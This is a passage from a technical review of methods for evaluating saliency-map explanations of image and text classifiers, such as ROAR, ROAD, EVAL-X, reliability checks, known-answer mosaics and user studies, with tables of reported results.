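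In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), who work on text, object to this way of stating the problem. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a given trained network, because the change in the input caused the change in the output. Asking what the network would have done if such inputs had been familiar, they say, means asking about a different network. They worry instead that the output on an unfamiliar input depends on arbitrary details of training. Suppose a network learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in training. The network's output for that token comes largely from its starting weights and settings, yet every importance score is measured against that output.

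A falling exclusion curve shows how the classifier behaves on masked images, but that behaviour may have little to do with what it learned from photographs. Researchers have tried to fix this by training networks on masked images, either to replace the classifier in the test or to make the classifier itself handle missing regions.

### Retraining for every explainer

Hooker and colleagues call their procedure ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A large fall in test accuracy is a good result for the explainer, because it means the remaining pixels can't make up for the ones removed. The team tested 18 explainers on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They also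 ran the reverse test, keeping the top pixels and removing the rest. With five training runs for each setting, the two tests required training 2,700 networks.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for an explainer.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random pixels | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
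| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random in almost every case, though guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three collections when only 10% of pixels were removed. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two points. The only clear successes were squared SmoothGrad, which squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

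This failure probably comes partly from ranking the plain maps' pixels by signed value, since removing the top 90% leaves the tenth with the most negative values. On Birdsnap, networks trained on that bottom tenth of Integrated Gradients' ranking reached 60.30% accuracy, compared with 62.64% for the top tenth and about 38% for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking are therefore rich in information, and a signed map does worse on ROAR because one of them stays in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the plain maps' values, so that only their size affected the ranking, the maps slightly outperformed random pixels. So the failure is stronger evidence against ranking by signed value in this kind of test than against the maps themselves.

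### What the new network learns

If accuracy doesn't fall, the map may have missed the important pixels, or other pixels may carry the same information. In the strawberry example, accuracy in ROAR would change little until both strawberries were gone. Hooker and colleagues test several removal levels partly because a sudden drop at one level can reveal a set of redundant features.

A harder problem is that the new network can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored, or to manage without evidence that the original one needed. The team's own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the second case, although they interpret it differently. Each example has 16 features:

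$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on the signal $z$. Only the first four features contain the signal, because the other entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are zero. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16 features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little extra noise. To test the worst possible ranking, the team fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposed the ranking as bad, while the test without retraining made it look good.

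But the fitted model does use those 12 features. If the noise is independent in each feature, the best weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

which is generally nonzero even where $\mathbf{a}$ is zero. The model uses the features without signal to cancel the disturbance in the other four. When they disappear, the disturbance is no longer cancelled and swamps the much weaker signal. A retrained model learns to do the cancelling with the four features that remain. The fall without retraining therefore reflected a real dependence of the original model, and ROAR hid it. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations that contrast two classes, makes a similar point when it describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset.

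### Why ROAR favours blurry maps

Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful explainers seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a related pattern on CIFAR-10, where its explainer did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps. Smoothing its maps closed the gap.

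Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this into a systematic test, which they extended in a 2026 version. They began with two rankings that contain no information about any classifier. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. After retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the accuracies were:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
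|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can predict scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which tend to be similar, but it can't recover the inside of a large masked rectangle. Squared SmoothGrad seems to mark compact areas, so its score of 12.40% on Birdsnap, compared with 38.12% for random pixels, may partly reflect the shape of the mask. Hooker and colleagues did not test it against a random block.

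Song and colleagues then processed real maps with either a slight blur or a filter that replaces each value with the highest one nearby. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, the blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the filter in 74. Without processing, the roughness of the removed area closely predicted the accuracy, with $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.95.

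Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, under which processing a signal without outside knowledge can't add information to it. A blurred map therefore can't contain more information about the classifier than the original map. In their extreme example, an image has two pixels and the first one determines the label. A map that ranks either pixel first, depending on the model, contains information about the model. A processing step that always ranks the first pixel on top removes all of that information but gets a perfect ROAR score.

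Some improvements from blurring could still be real despite the inequality. Gradient maps are noisy, so blurring one may bring its ranking closer to what the classifier relies on, just as averaging several readings of a noisy thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature without adding information. The rectangle experiment is more convincing because there was no information about the classifier to recover.

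### Class information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new network use information from the mask itself, apart from the visible pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained network can still get the right answer from the position of the blank area, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

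To measure how much real masks reveal about an image's class, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one explainer's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. The pattern of visible pixels may trace the object, which may be another reason why networks trained on either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels from Integrated Gradients did so well in the ROAR experiments.

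Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the pixel values reveal, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is what the mask reveals, and the last is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the fill is a recognisable constant, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the last term is zero and the second term counts in full towards the result.

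ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the mask harder for a network to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values become unknowns in a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the exact averages. A small network trained to spot replaced pixels was almost perfect when they were filled with a constant value, but made far more mistakes with ROAD.

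The new fill also made different versions of the test produce similar rankings. The table gives the correlation between these rankings for eight explainers on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
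| Retrained and not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary, so ROAD uses the original classifier. Scoring one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two tests can agree because they share a bias. All eight explainers were also versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, gives smooth maps better scores, and blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. The fill contributes to this because it rebuilds scattered pixels far better than large gaps, as in the random-pixel control of Trędowicz and colleagues.

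### One evaluation model for every mask

ROAR's network can learn to predict the class from the mask itself because it trains on masks that the explainer made. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training one network, EVAL-X, on masks chosen by coin toss. These masks have no connection to the class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from them. The same network can then score every explainer.

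L2X trains two networks together, a selector that chooses a few pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from those pixels alone. High accuracy is supposed to show that the selected pixels matter. But the selector sees the whole image, so it can classify the image itself and encode the answer in its choice of pixels, for example by choosing one position for every "3" and another for every "7". On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. When EVAL-X classified the images from the same pixels, accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. INVASE, a similar method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, which comes from the same team as EVAL-X and trains its predictor only on random masks, fell from 93.8% to 86.7%.

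Selectors can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In one artificial dataset, the sign of feature 11 decides whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. A selector can use feature 11 to choose the relevant group but pass on only that group, and the predictor can then apply the rule that matches the group it receives. INVASE selected feature 11 in only 41% of cases, while REAL-X always did. INVASE was more accurate than REAL-X when each used its own predictor (71.3% against 70.1%), but less accurate under EVAL-X (66.8% against 68.6%).

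EVAL-X learns from the true labels, so at its best it gives the probability of each label given the visible pixels. The evaluation model that Jethani and colleagues used for FastSHAP learns from the classifier's output instead. Scores computed with it therefore reflect the classifier's predictions, but not how the classifier arrives at them.

For example, suppose there are two equally common classes and a classifier uses only region A. Region B points to the same class as A in 90% of images, and both regions of the test image point to "dog". The ideal evaluation model averages the classifier's output over all images that match the visible regions, so it gives "dog" a probability of 1 if A is visible, 0.9 if only B is visible and 0.5 if neither is. With a neutral fill, the original classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1 if A is visible and 0.5 if it isn't, whether or not B is visible.

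| Ranking and network | Inclusion AUC | Exclusion AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B: original classifier | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| B, A: original classifier | 0.625 | 0.875 | −0.25 |
| A, B: evaluation model | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.05 |
| B, A: evaluation model | 0.825 | 0.875 | −0.05 |

The evaluation model still scores the correct ranking slightly better, but the difference disappears as the two regions approach perfect agreement. Under top-1 agreement, the metric used in the main FastSHAP results, the two rankings already get identical scores because B alone is enough to make "dog" the top class.

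A good Inclusion AUC from an evaluation model therefore shows that the top regions are enough to predict the classifier's output, but not that the classifier uses them. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a classifier recognises huskies by the dog or by the snow, because the two nearly always appear together in the training images. Hase and colleagues likewise object that EVAL-X's scores, which come from a separate network, may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the network that does the task.

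Covert and colleagues defend this kind of removal by arguing that only averaging over what could plausibly accompany the visible features is consistent with the standard rules of probability. That is a good reason to use it for measuring information, but it doesn't support claims about which pixels the network uses, because a network's internal calculation doesn't have to follow those rules.

### Maps that make a class look too likely

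Random masks stop the evaluation model from learning a code, but an explainer can still skew the model's prediction by choosing which evidence to show. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the probability of readmission is 55%. An explainer selecting evidence for readmission can leave out the word "denies", which raises the probability to 80%. The evaluation model interprets the remaining words correctly, but they are a one-sided selection from the note.

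Most popular explainers make a separate map for each class, so they are open to this problem. The worst case is an explainer that receives the true label and hides the evidence against it. The features it ranks highest can provably predict the label better than the full input does. This is called label leakage. An explainer that receives only the input can't do this on average, but if it makes its map for the predicted class, it can still make that class look more likely than it is.

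They therefore score inclusion with the log-likelihood of the true label:

$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\text{eval}}(y \mid \text{top } n\% \text{ of } x)\big]$$

where $n$ is drawn evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose the full input gives readmission a probability of 0.6 for a group of patients, and 60% of them are in fact readmitted. A balanced selection of features that keeps the probability at 0.6 has an average log-likelihood of $0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 = -0.67$. A one-sided selection that raises it to 0.9 for everyone gets $0.6\ln 0.9 + 0.4\ln 0.1 = -0.98$, which is worse. An insertion score that tracks the probability of the predicted class would prefer the one-sided selection, 0.9 to 0.6. The log-likelihood doesn't protect against explainers that know the true label, however. If they push the correct answer to 0.9 every time, they get −0.11, far better than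 the full input allows.

The best map under this score keeps the probabilities of all classes as close as possible to those for the full input. The team calls explainers with this aim distribution-aware and built two, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, by changing what SHAP-S (KernelSHAP with a surrogate model) and FastSHAP measure. The experiments used heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. Many of the ordinary explainers, when given the true label, scored higher with some of the features than with all of them. Label leakage could cause this, but so could an imperfect evaluation model. The distribution-aware explainers, which can't leak the label on average, exceeded the full-input score only slightly, and only on two of the datasets, so most of the excess in the ordinary methods probably comes from leakage.

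In the more realistic case, where the ordinary explainers use the predicted class, the iAUC scores were closer:

| Explainer | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |

Higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The distribution-aware version scores clearly higher in both pairs on heart recordings and in the FastSHAP pair on retinal photographs. The confidence intervals overlap in the other three comparisons. On heart recordings, Grad-CAM, which makes ordinary class-specific maps, scored −0.069 and practically tied with the best method. The theory describes the ideal map, but none of the tested explainers optimises the score directly.

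Jethani and colleagues add that one-sided maps can be useful. For example, a chemist looking for the parts of a molecule that stop bacteria from growing wants evidence for that outcome only.

### Networks that tolerate missing patches

The evaluator wouldn't need a second network if the original classifier could handle images with missing regions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of removing 16 by 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for a convolutional ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for a small vision transformer, ViT-S.

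When half of the image was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the photograph. The transformer usually kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, it tended to be a related class. The team calls the ResNet's behaviour missingness bias.

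They also checked whether an exclusion test could distinguish good maps from bad ones. For each network, they removed the top patches according to four maps: LIME's map for that network, LIME's map for a copy trained from a different random start, LIME's map for the other architecture, and a random map. On the ResNet, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME's maps from the random one. On the transformer, the network's own map had the largest effect, the copy's map had the second largest, and the ResNet's map and the random map had little effect.

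LIME made the transformer's map by leaving out patches, as the test does, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. The copy's map had the same advantage and still came second, and the ResNet's map also matched its test but gained nothing from it. The result is good evidence that, on the transformer, the test responds to something specific to the network. It is weaker evidence that leaving out patches is neutral. A transformer trained on complete images hasn't been trained on incomplete sets of patches either. A stable prediction shows that it tolerates missing patches, but it may still treat the remaining ones differently than it would in the full image. The method also can't test regions smaller than one patch and doesn't work for convolutional networks.

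For some models, an alternative is to include masked images in training. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of the patches missing at random, its predictions became much more stable. The same training made almost no difference to the transformer. Hase and colleagues recommend a similar approach for text, which they call counterfactual training. They add a masked copy of every example to each training batch. Each copy keeps its original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points.

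The advantage over EVAL-X and ROAR is that the evaluator tests the same network that makes the predictions, but that network has to be trained this way from the start. Someone who wants to audit an existing classifier with this method would have to replace it, and the replacement may rely on different evidence.

Hase and colleagues argue that the scores then reflect what the network has learned from data, which seems right. But a network trained to classify images from a few random regions learns how well those regions predict the class, just as EVAL-X does. In the example with regions A and B, it would learn to use B whenever A is hidden, even if it doesn't use B when both are visible. Its response to B alone would be learned and reliable, but it wouldn't show that B contributed to the prediction for the full image.

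## Checks against other metrics, known answers and human users

Most of the experiments so far had no correct saliency map to compare with, so they could show that a setting changes the ranking of explainers, but not which ranking is right. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of intelligence or personality, because they can't observe the true value directly. They call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. A scale that gives the same person a different weight every time is neither, so inconsistent results are a reason to distrust a test even if nobody knows the right answers.

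### Treating each image as an examiner

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to removal scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. The maps came from the absolute gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives only positive values), with an edge detector as a control.

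Two of their three scores were versions of AOPC, the average fall in the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed. They removed single pixels, either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF), up to 100 of the 1,024 in each image. A good map should have a high AOPC for MoRF and a low one for LeRF. The third score, which they call faithfulness, is the correlation between pixels' saliency values and the falls in probability from changing them one at a time. They calculated every score with two fills, the dataset's mean colour and random colours.

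With MoRF removal, gradient times input had the best average with the mean-colour fill, and DeepSHAP had the best with the random-colour fill. With LeRF removal, both fills gave the same ranking, roughly the reverse of the MoRF one. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. The averages have very narrow confidence intervals, so chance can't explain the reversal.

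Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps are lowest in large areas of even colour, where replacing pixels with the mean colour removes little information. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP also produce negative values, so LeRF removal starts with the pixels that supposedly count against the class. Removing them should raise the probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, the same explainers beat a random order. Part of the reversal may therefore come from the upper limit on probabilities, and might disappear if the test used logits. The test also stops after 100 pixels, so the LeRF results correspond to only the last tenth of an inclusion curve.

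### Agreement between images

To measure reliability, Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as an examiner who ranks the explainers. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the examiners agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than random rankings would. The team's other statistic, Spearman's correlation, compares the order of values in two lists, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. When the same explainers are ranked on many images without ties, alpha is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of images.

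| Score | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Psychologists often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. That value is partly due to the edge detector, which is nearly always at the same end of the MoRF ranking. Without the edge detector, the value falls to 0.37.

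Low agreement between single images doesn't make an average over many images unreliable. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ examiners whose rankings have an average correlation of $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.13$ and 1,000 images, the result is 0.99, so another 1,000 images of the same kind would give nearly the same average ranking. The low alphas therefore matter more to someone judging the map for one X-ray than to someone reading a table of averages. They may also reflect real differences, since one explainer could be better on frogs and another on trucks. In either case, as Tomsett and colleagues conclude, the explainer with the best average may not be the best for the next image.

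### Agreement between explainers and between scores

The team also checked whether different explainers get their good and bad scores on the same images. Leaving out the edge detector, the average correlation between explainers ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 for MoRF, depending on the settings, but only from 0.13 to 0.18 for faithfulness. Finally, they correlated pairs of scores across images, separately for each explainer. Except in the last row, the fill is the mean colour:

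| Scores compared | Absolute gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with random and with mean colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude from the low and variable correlations that the scores don't measure the same thing. The signs of the correlations in the third row support this conclusion more strongly than their sizes do. A good map has a high MoRF value and a low LeRF value, so if both scores measured map quality, their correlation should be negative. For DeepSHAP it is 0.77, so images with better MoRF scores tended to have worse LeRF scores.

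If these are correlations between raw scores, a likely reason is that some predictions are more fragile than others. Removing any 100 pixels from an image with a fragile prediction lowers the probability a lot, which raises both values whatever the map. The differences between classes fit this explanation, since frogs had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes. Fragile predictions could also cause much of the agreement between explainers on MoRF. Subtracting each image's score for a random ranking would remove much of the effect, and so would subtracting the exclusion score from the inclusion score.

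Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network. They stress that their results show such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are, and they recommend repeating the checks for each new network and dataset.

### Fourteen metrics and three useless maps

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics on nine explainers and three dummy maps (random values, an edge detector and a blob at the centre). The tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

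Two of the metrics were exclusion scores. Pixel flipping, which is the same as deletion, removed pixels in 224 steps, and selectivity removed 14-by-14-pixel patches from the ImageNet photographs. Insertion wasn't among the metrics, and the nearest equivalent was a monotonicity score, which adds features from least to most important and counts how often the probability rises.

The team compared metrics using Kendall's tau. For rankings without ties, tau is the number of pairs of explainers that both metrics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Pixel flipping and selectivity had a tau of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, so they put about 59 of the 66 pairs in the same order. But no two of the six faithfulness metrics had a significant correlation on every network and dataset. Two measures of how concentrated a map is had a tau of at least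 0.94 on all of them, which makes one of the two nearly redundant.

The team then repeated the faithfulness tests on ImageNet with black, white and two kinds of random fill. The tau between the results for two fills was sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping but always above 0.85 for selectivity. This is encouraging for Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC, which, like selectivity, use squares instead of single pixels. However, all four fills destroy a region's content completely, and the test didn't include blur or inpainting.

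No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy maps low. Pixel flipping and selectivity both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, so selectivity's consistency across fills doesn't show that it is accurate. The random map's good rank probably comes from the scattering effect that Wang and Wang found. The monotonicity score put the central blob first on one dataset and last on another. On VGG-16, the average ranks of all the maps were so close that the metrics hardly separated them.

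A different kind of comparison avoids altered images altogether. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* takes one image, makes a map for every class, and puts the maps side by side as the columns of a matrix, each scaled to add up to one. The matrix has a list of singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which describe how strongly it can stretch an input in different directions. A small $\sigma_1$ means that the maps are stable, and a large overall size means that they differ between classes. The two combine into one score:

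$$\text{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}{\sigma_1}$$

On handwritten digits and ImageNet, pixel flipping partly captured the trade-off between these two properties. The two procedures are so different that their agreement gives some support to both, but a high spectral score doesn't prove that a map is faithful. An explainer could give each class an arbitrary patch, with all the patches the same size and none overlapping. The singular values would then all be equal and the score would be at its maximum, even though the maps had nothing to do with the network.

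### Tasks with a known answer

Testing validity directly requires a case in which the correct map is known. Boxes drawn by people don't provide this, because the network may rely on the background. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes trusting such boxes as a form of confirmation bias.

A common alternative is to train a network on artificial data in which only certain features predict the label, but the network may not use exactly those features. For instance, the best linear model for the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues also relied on the 12 features that carried no signal. *AttributionLab* avoids this problem by also setting the network's weights by hand, so we know for certain which features the network uses.

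The earlier two-region and three-region models have the same advantage. Their removal scores identified the correct map when the regions contributed independently, but not always when one region could replace another.

The disadvantage of a designed network is that it is much simpler than an ordinary classifier. Tomsett and colleagues first tried to obtain correct maps by generating images from fixed rules. This worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't match those they later got with a more complex model and dataset. A metric that passes on a designed network could therefore still fail on photographs, although failing on the designed network is reason to doubt it. Planted evidence also tends to be compact, with few substitutes elsewhere in the image. These conditions favour removal scores, and photographs often lack them.

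Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested maps from ordinary ImageNet classifiers against a coarser known answer, the location of the target class in a two-by-two mosaic of photographs. Two of the photographs show the target class and two show other classes. A good map for the target class should put its positive values on the two target photographs. One of the paper's metrics, precision, is the share of the positive values that falls there. Maps that ignore the class should score about 0.5.

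Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently the mosaics rank explainers. For precision with a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With the smaller VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. Most of these values are well above the ones Tomsett and colleagues found for removal, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because the mosaic tests included B-cos, a modified network with built-in maps. A method that is very different from the rest can raise alpha, as the edge detector did on CIFAR-10.

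Even the reliable mosaic metrics ranked the explainers differently. B-cos did well on precision but had a specificity close to zero, because specificity depends on negative values in the other photographs and B-cos produces almost none. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map marking a single pixel on a target photograph would get perfect scores. Their results show that a known-answer test can be consistent, but not whether the same maps would score best on insertion or deletion, because the researchers didn't apply those metrics to the mosaics.

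### Edited photographs

Photographs with a local AI edit seem to offer a known answer without an artificial network. If a detector of AI-made images flags one as fake, the evidence should lie in the edited area. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 edited product photographs from an online marketplace, making 17 maps and a random one for each. They scored each map by AOPC, with blur as the fill and the detector's logit as the output, and by its overlap with the area the editing tool was asked to change. The region ensemble in the table is their own method and combines three superpixel-based maps.

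| Map | AOPC advantage over random | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 |
| Raw attention | 0.065 | 0.387 |
| Blob at the centre | 0.037 | 0.462 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 | 0.380 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | 0.183 |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |

Twelve of the 17 maps clearly beat the random one on AOPC. The central blob and the edge detector did not, although the blob came second on overlap with the edit among the maps with usable results for every photograph. The removal test did better than the overlap comparison in this respect, because it gave low scores to maps made without the detector.

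Kuturin and colleagues report that the AOPC ranking follows none of their rankings by location, but their figures suggest partial agreement. The Spearman correlation between AOPC and overlap is 0.65 among the 14 explainers with enough usable maps, and 0.39 when the blob and the edge detector are included. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from these two maps, which do well on overlap because edits are often near the centre or on a distinct object.

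The edited area is also a questionable ground truth. One of the three editing tools made a median of 34.5% of its changes outside the target area, while the other two made about 1% or less. The detector classified only 75 of the 200 photographs as fake, so most had no fake verdict to explain.

Many AI editing tools compress and rebuild the whole photograph, which leaves a faint trace even where the content hasn't changed. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) restored the original pixels outside the edited area in 30,000 edited images. They concluded that leading detectors largely fail to identify the AI-made content and rely on the trace instead. A correct map for such a detector would cover the whole image, so a comparison with the edited area would count it as wrong.

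The original photograph could also serve as an unusually good fill, because putting its pixels back into the edited area removes the edit without leaving a grey hole or adding AI-made pixels, as an inpainter would. Kuturin and colleagues endorse the idea, but they used blur for the rankings above and the mean colour for a check on an earlier version of their detector. On that version, switching from blur to the mean colour turned the average disadvantage of their superpixel maps into an advantage, but all the intervals included zero, so the change of sign could be due to chance. Original pixels would not solve the problem for detectors that rely on the trace either, because restoring only the edited area would leave most of the trace in place.

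The earlier detector also shows how much such results depend on the classifier. It labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the maps scored better than the random one. If the classifier's output hardly responds to the edit, a removal test has little change to measure.

### Do better scores mean more helpful maps?

People usually want a saliency map to help with a task, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested 1,150 participants to measure how much maps help. They studied examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers on new images. A map counted as useful if the people who had seen it predicted better than those who hadn't.

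Participants worked on three tasks: noticing that a classifier is biased, learning how it distinguishes images that untrained people find difficult, and understanding its mistakes. An explainer's usefulness varied widely across these tasks, and none of the faithfulness metrics predicted it. A removal score therefore can't replace a user test when choosing an explainer for a particular group of users.

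Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a more practical task. They showed 320 non-experts an image, a ResNet-34's top-1 class and its confidence, and asked whether the class was correct. Some participants also saw a map. Others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The maps came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small area that gives the class a high score, or from a salient-object detector that doesn't use the classifier at all. The test included natural images and adversarial ones. The table gives the average accuracy of the participants in per cent:

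| Shown with the prediction | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. The similar training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the object detector. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. Extremal Perturbation looks for an area sufficient for the prediction, which is roughly what Inclusion AUC rewards. Seeing such an area may have made a wrong breed look more convincing, though the study didn't test this.

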